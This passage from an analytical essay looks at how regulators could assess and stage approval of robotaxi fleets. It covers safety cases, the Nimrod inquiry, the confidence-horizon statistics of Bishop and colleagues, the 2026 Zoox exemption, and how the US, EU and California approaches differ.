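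The proposal is more realistic than a demand for complete proof. Waymo repaired the school-bus fault quickly but incompletely, which shows both the proposal's value and its limits. The proposal also depends heavily on safety culture, which outsiders can barely measure. Feedback is useful only if the company reports it honestly, and California accused Cruise of not doing so.

### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

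On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaked fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct, and that a competent safety case would have identified the danger. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but QinetiQ, the independent adviser, still approved the work. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

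Engineers had a good model of what happens when fuel meets hot metal, but they did not apply it. A long record of safe operation encouraged them to treat the safety case as paperwork. Robotaxi developers face the same temptation as they accumulate miles without incident, and they know less about how their systems fail.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, since people arguing that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Favarò and colleagues reply to her directly. Waymo's template has a column for the limits of each argument and another for alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. People who did not develop the test methods write the case, the methods' developers check it for accuracy, and a further reviewer looks for bias. These precautions are sensible, but everyone involved works for Waymo. A company could go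 further by rewarding someone for defeating the argument. Haddon-Cave suggested the name "risk case", which would at least remind the writers to look for risks.

Critics also object that a good process is weak evidence of a good outcome, and Favarò and colleagues themselves write that "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS". Waymo (2025) announced that the inspection company TÜV SÜD had audited the management of its safety case and its remote assistance programme, with interviews and a site visit lasting several days. Both met the industry guidance that TÜV SÜD used. About two months later, the remote worker gave the wrong answer about the bus in Austin. One mistake does not discredit the audit, because even an excellent programme will make some. But the announcement gives no error rate for remote workers, which the small safety case needs.

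An assessor learns more from bad process evidence than from good. Finding that a company doesn't retest its cars after updates is important, even if the cars have not yet crashed. A safety case can also commit the company to figures that can be checked against later driving, such as one wrong release per 800 answers. If the real rate is one in 100, the company cannot easily claim that its original argument still holds.

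Outsiders often can't check any of this, because the evidence is confidential. In *Waymo cars coming to London*, Ladkin (2025) told a member of a mailing list for safety engineers that he didn't know whether Waymo had a public, externally verified safety case. Torc, another developer of self-driving trucks, says it has hired a third party to assess its arguments and the quality of the evidence for each claim. That is closer to what an assessor needs than a review of procedures, though the Nimrod also had an independent adviser. An assessor with access to the evidence should be free to raise its own doubts, such as about what a car does when a remote worker misreads a bus's signals, and to ask the company for a demonstration.

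## How should permission to drive be granted, widened and withdrawn?

An assessor who finds a safety case convincing still has to decide how many cars to allow, on which streets and for how long. Under staged approval, the authority permits a small amount of driving at first, then expands or reduces it as evidence arrives. This lets the authority approve a small deployment on evidence too weak to justify opening a whole city, and unpredicted failures may appear while only a few cars are on the road.

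### Approval on the model of medicines

London and Danks proposed a scheme of this kind in 2018. They doubted that anyone could write a fixed performance standard for a system that has to identify its own situation, so they took as their model the US Food and Drug Administration, which is used to approving products without knowing exactly when or why they work. Saripalli drew the same comparison that year, but he mainly wanted to judge a finished car by its results. London and Danks cared more about the order in which the evidence is collected.

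Under their proposal, the regulator would approve what they call an ensemble of the hardware, the software, and the developer's written assumptions about where the car will drive, how much conditions vary there and how the car should behave in each. If any of these changed, the regulator would evaluate the ensemble again. Even a delivery truck with a few fixed routes will sometimes need a detour because a road is closed. Its developer would have to show that the truck can cope with any detour, or accept a narrower permission.

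Testing would proceed in three stages:

1. In early-phase testing, developers use simulation and closed sites. They vary conditions systematically until the car fails, which shows where it works and where it starts to degrade.
2. In transitional testing, the car drives on real roads, in ideal conditions at first and then in harder ones. Developers design each test to examine a particular condition. London and Danks stress that this is different from putting cars on public roads and recording what happens.
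3. In confirmatory testing, developers measure how reliably the car performs in uncontrolled conditions over a long enough period. Trained engineers supervise at first and investigate every intervention, and a repair may send the car back for more transitional tests.

Approval would cover only the conditions in which the car had met its benchmarks, such as a certain number of driving hours without human intervention. Monitoring would continue after approval, as it does for medicines. The regulator could demand all of a developer's data in confidence and order changes to cars it had already approved. It could also pass lessons between companies that would never share them directly. Peng tried to collect hard cases from developers and failed, which suggests how useful this would be.

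The comparison with medicines is weaker in some ways than London and Danks allow. A pill's composition stays the same from patient to patient, whereas a fleet keeps receiving new software. A doctor decides who should take a drug and monitors the results, but nobody does this for robotaxi passengers. One patient's reaction to a drug is mostly independent of another's, while cars with the same software are liable to fail together, which is a reason to expand their use in smaller steps than a drug company would take.

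To start with easy conditions, a regulator also has to know which conditions are easy for the driving system. Those that are easy for people, such as dry daylight, may not be. Li and colleagues found driving systems that passed hard cases and failed milder ones, so a fleet that has moved from easy streets to difficult ones may still have undetected weaknesses on the easy ones.

### Licences that name their conditions

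Two years earlier, the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US Department of Defense, had proposed a similar scheme based on the driving licence. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) points out that an ordinary licence covers only certain vehicles and purposes, and that a motorcycle or a bus needs a different one. It proposes licensing a military machine for stated missions in stated environments, based on arguments much like safety cases. A licence would mean that there was enough assurance for the purpose at hand, not proof beyond all doubt.

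Their example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. Suppose testing shows that high winds push it off course and make its speed estimates less accurate, so that it risks hitting trees, buildings and utility poles. Its first licence would cover light winds over flat ground. Later licences might add heavier winds or tall obstacles, but not both together, and general operation would come last.

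The drone's developers can choose sensible steps because they have a partial model of error. They know that wind and obstacles are dangerous in combination. A regulator without such a model cannot tell which combinations of conditions matter. Ten conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways, so nobody will issue a separate licence for each.

Tate and colleagues also recommended periodic recertification for systems that learn, and argued that testing them may never end. That advice suits robotaxis too, although developers usually make the changes to their software. The school-bus fault came with a software release on streets where Waymo's cars were already driving, so a licence that limited only where and in what weather the cars could drive would not have contained it. A licence also has to limit how much driving a new version does before anyone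 has checked it.

### How large can each step be?

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use the evidence so far to calculate how much further a fleet can drive before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit. They call this amount of driving the confidence horizon. Like the earlier calculations of failure-free miles, theirs uses conservative Bayesian inference, but its goal is much more modest than showing that a car is safer than people.

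In the simplest version, the assessor states a probability $P$ that the system has no design fault that could ever cause a mishap. Suppose the system has driven for an amount $T$ without one, and the assessor wants to allow a further $kT$. If the system does have a fault, let $x$ be the chance that it would have got through the first $T$ anyway. The probability that the next $kT$ is also clean is then

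$$\frac{P + (1-P)\,x^{k+1}}{P + (1-P)\,x}.$$

Nobody knows $x$, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest chance of a clean run. With $P = 0.8$ and $k = 3$, that value is about 0.61, and the chance is about 90%. The most worrying system is one that had a good chance of surviving the trial so far but has only a 22% chance of surviving one three times as long, because a much worse system would probably have failed already and a much better one would probably survive the longer run.

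Small steps need surprisingly little initial confidence. For a 90% chance of no mishap, Bishop and colleagues give these figures:

| Further driving, as a multiple of clean driving so far | Initial confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 100 | 89% |

An assessor who thinks the system is only slightly more likely than not to be sound can still justify allowing it to drive half as far again as it already has. To allow a hundred times the distance already driven, the assessor must begin almost as confident as they want to be at the end, because the incident-free driving so far adds almost nothing to their confidence.

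No assessor could be 80% sure that a robotaxi has no dangerous fault at all. Bishop and colleagues therefore suppose 80% confidence that it has no more than one accident per 100 million km. Test cars that each drive 10,000 km a month would cover a million km in their first 100 vehicle-months, and a car that good would have only a 1% chance of an accident in that distance. For this early period, treating it as faultless makes little difference. The trial can then grow as follows, with at most about a 10% chance of a mishap in each new step:

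| Month | Cars | Clean vehicle-months by the end | Further vehicle-months justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet stays at nine cars after the third month, the 39 vehicle-months will last another 4.3 months. By then the fleet will qualify for a longer horizon, provided nothing has gone wrong.

Thirteen vehicle-months is only 130,000 km. A car that killed someone every million km, roughly 150 times the American human rate, would have an 88% chance of killing no one over that distance. The trial is therefore almost no evidence that the car is as safe as a human driver. The assessor can still defend a claim about the next few months, but that claim rests mostly on the assessor's 80% figure.

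The calculation gives the least protection at the start. Before the first car has driven, the method guarantees only an 80% chance of a clean first month, because the worst possible system would fail at once. That month needs another safeguard, such as a well-monitored safety driver. Koopman objects more broadly, in the summary of a talk on his blog, Safe Autonomy, that using mishap-free testing to justify more testing exposes other road users to undue risk, even when the argument is that the system is probably perfect. He would base each step on the safety case instead, widening permission when the argument for safety gets stronger, not merely because nothing has happened yet.

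The two approaches are more compatible than the objection suggests. Bishop and colleagues say that their 80% must come from verification, simulation and track tests, and that this work has to continue alongside the driving. If the assessor starts out believing only that the system fails no more than once in 1,000 trips, the method will still predict about one failure in 1,000 after a billion clean trips. An authority could require both a clean run and new evidence for the weakest part of the safety case before it allows the next step.

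### Growing too fast

A horizon measured in vehicle-months shrinks quickly on the calendar when new cars keep arriving. If a fleet grows at a constant rate and has driven for a time $t$ without a mishap, its total driving is proportional to $t^2$. A horizon of $k$ times its past driving therefore lasts for a further

$$\left(\sqrt{k+1} - 1\right)t.$$

With $k = 3$, a fleet that has grown steadily for a year may keep growing for one more year, while a fleet that has stayed the same size for a year may operate at that size for three more.

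Bishop and colleagues give an example of vehicles for a closed and well-understood site, such as a mine, where a high probability of having no dangerous fault is more believable. The assessor starts out 92% confident that the vehicles have no such fault, and wants a 95% chance of no mishap in future operation. If five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, that record justifies ten more years with the same five. If ten new vehicles then start work every month, it justifies only about ten more months. Adding three a month for the first year, and ten a month after that, keeps the justified period above 15 months. An authority can therefore give itself more time to react by limiting how fast a fleet grows, without stopping its growth.

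Fleet size also determines how much harm a fault does after someone has found it. Ten cars driving for ten months cover the same distance as a hundred cars driving for one. If a fault causes a dangerous event once per 50 vehicle-months, either trial has an 86% chance of revealing it. But if the company then takes a week to understand the event and stop its cars, the hundred cars will average about 0.46 further events and the ten cars about 0.05. A fleet of 3,000 would average about 14. Fast reactions can partly substitute for slow growth, so a company that can reliably stop every car within an hour can reasonably ask to expand in larger steps than one that needs a week.

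All of this depends on somebody noticing the first event. Waymo could have limited the autumn 2025 school-bus violations by giving the new release to 100 cars for a month before the other 3,000. But Austin's bus drivers had reported nothing, so the month might have passed without a complaint and been counted as free of violations. In his talk, Koopman criticizes phased software releases on the same grounds as phased testing.

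An authority therefore has to say what a company must look for and record. Salako and Muhammad, who warn about coarse logs, suggest recording the software version for each decision by a car's safety monitor, along with the sensor inputs needed to review the decision later and the conditions at the time, such as a dry urban street by day at 10 to 15 metres per second. Reviewers would then judge each decision against a rule fixed in advance. Storing every decision may be impractical, but with records like these a regulator could count clean driving separately for each set of conditions, and avoid treating clean driving on dry days as evidence of safety on wet nights.

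### What the first failure should do

In the simplest version of the method, one mishap removes all confidence in the system because it proves that the system has a fault. Confidence can fall almost as far even if we assume that a good car sometimes has accidents. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a car averages one accident per 100 million km, and thinks that otherwise it averages one per million km. If the car has an accident in its first 100,000 km, the probability that it has the lower accident rate drops from 80% to about 4%. The authority should stop the expansion immediately and treat the accident as a reason to doubt every car with the same software.

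A rule that strict cannot last, since even an excellent fleet will eventually have a serious accident. A car that meets a target of one accident per 100 million km has about a 10% chance of having an accident within its first 10 million km, and a 50% chance within 70 million. Bishop and colleagues accept that their method does not yet cover the period after the first accidents and before there are enough to calculate a reliable rate.

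In the meantime, an authority could set one trigger for withdrawing permission based on the kind of failure and another based on the number of failures. If a car does something the safety case said it would not do, such as driving away from a stopped school bus, its permission to drive in those conditions should lapse until the company can explain the event and show that the explanation covers all similar events. This trigger need not depend on injuries, since a trigger that did would not have applied to the school-bus and freeway incidents, in which nobody was hurt.

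For ordinary crashes, the authority can decide in advance how many will trigger a restriction. Suppose a large fleet normally has 11 injury crashes every four weeks, and the limit is 20. If the fleet's safety has not changed, it will still reach the limit by chance in about 1% of four-week periods, or about once every eight years.

If an update doubles the crash rate, the trigger has a 69% chance of firing within the first four weeks. A lower limit would catch more bad updates but also flag more good ones. The company and the authority can discuss this trade-off much more calmly in advance than in the week after a crash.

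Lifting a restriction needs evidence too. London and Danks would send a repaired car back to an earlier stage of testing. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to learned systems may make the failure rate rise and fall without steady improvement, and Waymo's repeated problems with closed freeway lanes closely fit that description. The fleet should return smaller than before and then grow again.

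### The American exemption for Zoox

In July 2026 the US government adopted a form of staged approval for a commercial robotaxi. Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so it cannot comply with several federal rules that assume a human driver. NHTSA (2026) exempted it from parts of eight standards, including those on mirrors, wipers, brakes and crash protection. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, and Hunton calls it the first commercial exemption for robotaxis. In an earlier letter, NHTSA had allowed Zoox to demonstrate only the individual vehicles listed there, and had not allowed it to earn revenue from rides.

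The exemption comes with Operational Authorizations, which NHTSA may update and expand as Zoox's driving system matures. The law firm Baker Donelson explains that a manufacturer can start building and deploying vehicles immediately under an initial authorization and ask for changes later. The limit is 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, keep its remote operators in the United States, and not sell the vehicles to the public (Carrier Management, 2026). NHTSA will adjust the conditions based on how the vehicles behave, and Morrison said it could "pull the exemption" over major safety issues.

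Much of this resembles what London and Danks describe. But the legal test for the exemption was whether the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the waived standards, and those standards cover equipment. Morrison was confident that Zoox's equipment passes. He said the agency still wants to make sure of the driving system, and the authorizations serve that purpose.

A recall just before the grant shows why they matter. On 8 July, 23 days before the exemption took effect, Zoox reported that its software might fail to detect heavy smoke and let a car drive into an active emergency scene. The recall notice (NHTSA, 2026) covers 105 driving systems, which Zoox has since updated.

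If those 105 systems were roughly the whole fleet, they would drive about 105 vehicle-years in a year. If Zoox then added 2,500 cars evenly over the next year, as the annual limit permits, the fleet would drive about 1,355 vehicle-years, or 13 times as much. By the method of Bishop and colleagues, an assessor who began 80% confident and then saw a clean first year could promise only an 84% chance of a clean second one. NHTSA can use the authorizations to hold Zoox to smaller increases, and it would be wise to do so.

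Another weakness of the exemption is that NHTSA gained this control only because of the design of Zoox's cabin. Waymo's current fleet needs no such exemption, so NHTSA has not set comparable conditions on how it expands. A company with much worse software could also avoid such conditions by keeping a steering wheel, even if nobody used it. The agency can still investigate and order recalls, but only once it can point to a defect.

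### The same questions elsewhere

Zoox still needs state permits, and Hunton notes that California requires more than most states. California and the European Union divide the decisions differently than NHTSA does.

| | US exemption for Zoox | EU type approval | California permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | NHTSA | A member state's authority | The motor vehicle department, and the utilities commission for paid rides |
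| On what evidence? | Overall safety equal to that of a vehicle meeting the waived standards | An assessment of the design against written specifications | The company's own testing and its statement that the car is safe |
| Who chooses the driving tests? | Nobody yet, as there is no federal driving test | The authority or its technical service | The company |
| What must the company report? | Crashes and inappropriate stops, among other things | Performance in service | Crashes, among other things |
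| What can end permission? | Major safety issues | A serious risk or a breach of the rules | An unreasonable risk to the public |

Europe handles driving tests best, because an outside body can choose cases the developer did not prepare for. NHTSA's planned competency tests may eventually fill this gap in the United States. European approval of a vehicle type doesn't by itself control how fast a fleet grows, but member states can do so through traffic rules. Germany already approves the area of operation separately from the vehicle.

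California relies more than other regulators on the company's word before granting permission, but it has also intervened the most afterwards. It asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine, suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and later barred Waymo from freeways while leaving it on city streets. The freeway ban is the best of these precedents because it removed permission where the failures had happened and let a service with a good injury record keep running everywhere else.

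Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and it lets the government vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The United Nations rules of June 2026 use a similar standard. Members of the UN agreement with mutual acceptance have six months to object to a new regulation, so the rules could not take effect under that agreement before the end of 2026. China's mandatory standard of August 2026 sets national product requirements. None of these specifies how many cars an authority should allow in the first year, and "careful and competent" is hard to turn into a numerical threshold for suspension.

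### The cost of waiting

Every stage takes time, and human drivers keep killing people in the meantime. Kalra, who had calculated the 275-million-mile figure with Paddock, and David Groves argued in 2017 that waiting for nearly perfect cars would lead to more deaths.

The number of lives at stake depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose a million robotaxis each drive 50,000 miles a year, a little less than Waymo's cars do. At the American average, human drivers covering the same total distance would kill about 545 people a year. If the robotaxis kill half as many, a rule that delays the whole expansion by a year results in about 270 more deaths. If they kill three times as many, they will cause about 1,090 extra deaths a year until someone stops them. A fleet of 1,000 with that same death rate would cause about one extra death a year.

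This is a good argument for starting early with a small fleet instead of demanding perfection, but a poor one for skipping stages. The cars will save lives only if they are safer than human drivers, which the early stages are meant to test. A fleet of 1,000 cars is about four times as likely to go a year without a death if its death rate is half that of human drivers as it is if the rate is three times theirs. That is useful evidence, but not enough to justify deploying a million cars. Injuries and near misses from the same year would add much more.

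A developer can keep building, simulating and repairing while it collects evidence from 1,000 cars, so a year-long trial may delay the final fleet by much less than a year. The trial may also prevent the kind of early disaster that sets back every company. London and Danks expect badly performing cars to damage trust in the whole market, and they count protection from such competitors as a benefit for careful developers.

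### People who never agreed to the trial

Pedestrians in San Francisco cannot opt out of a robotaxi trial without leaving the street, whereas patients in a drug trial give their consent. London and Danks call this a legitimate ethical concern that their scheme only partly answers. They argue that some failures will appear only on real roads, so the best response is to admit that an experiment is taking place and give a regulator the power to change or stop it. That seems right but incomplete. Public notice, published results and a say for the city concerned would do more to address the concern, though none of them amounts to individual consent. In March, NHTSA (2026) did ask for public comment on Zoox's application, including on what conditions to attach.

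Total harm can also fall while some groups are hurt more often. Suppose robotaxis cut deaths in a city from 100 to 80 while deaths among road workers rise from 2 to 6. The city is safer overall, but the road workers have a reasonable complaint. Waymo's record shows no sign of such a shift for pedestrians, whom its cars injure far less often than human drivers do. But its known failures have clustered around school buses, construction zones and emergency scenes, where the people exposed are children and workers who get little benefit from the rides. An authority could set separate limits for these groups and refuse to let fewer injuries elsewhere offset theirs.

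Narrowing or withdrawing permission may be the hardest part of any staged scheme. By the time a serious problem emerges, commuters may have given up their cars, and the company will have investors and employees to defend. London and Danks foresee a related difficulty in creating the regulator they propose, because the benefits are spread across the public while a few developers bear the costs and have reason to resist. They also worry that the industry would capture the regulator.

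California showed that a regulator can withdraw permission when it took away Cruise's permits, but Cruise was still fairly small. Halting a service that carries a large part of a city's traffic would be harder. Permissions that expire help, because the company then has to make the case for continuing. Zoox's exemption expires after two years, by which time it could have 5,000 vehicles on the road. With that many, a regulator will find it easier to bar them from one road or one kind of weather than to shut down the whole service.
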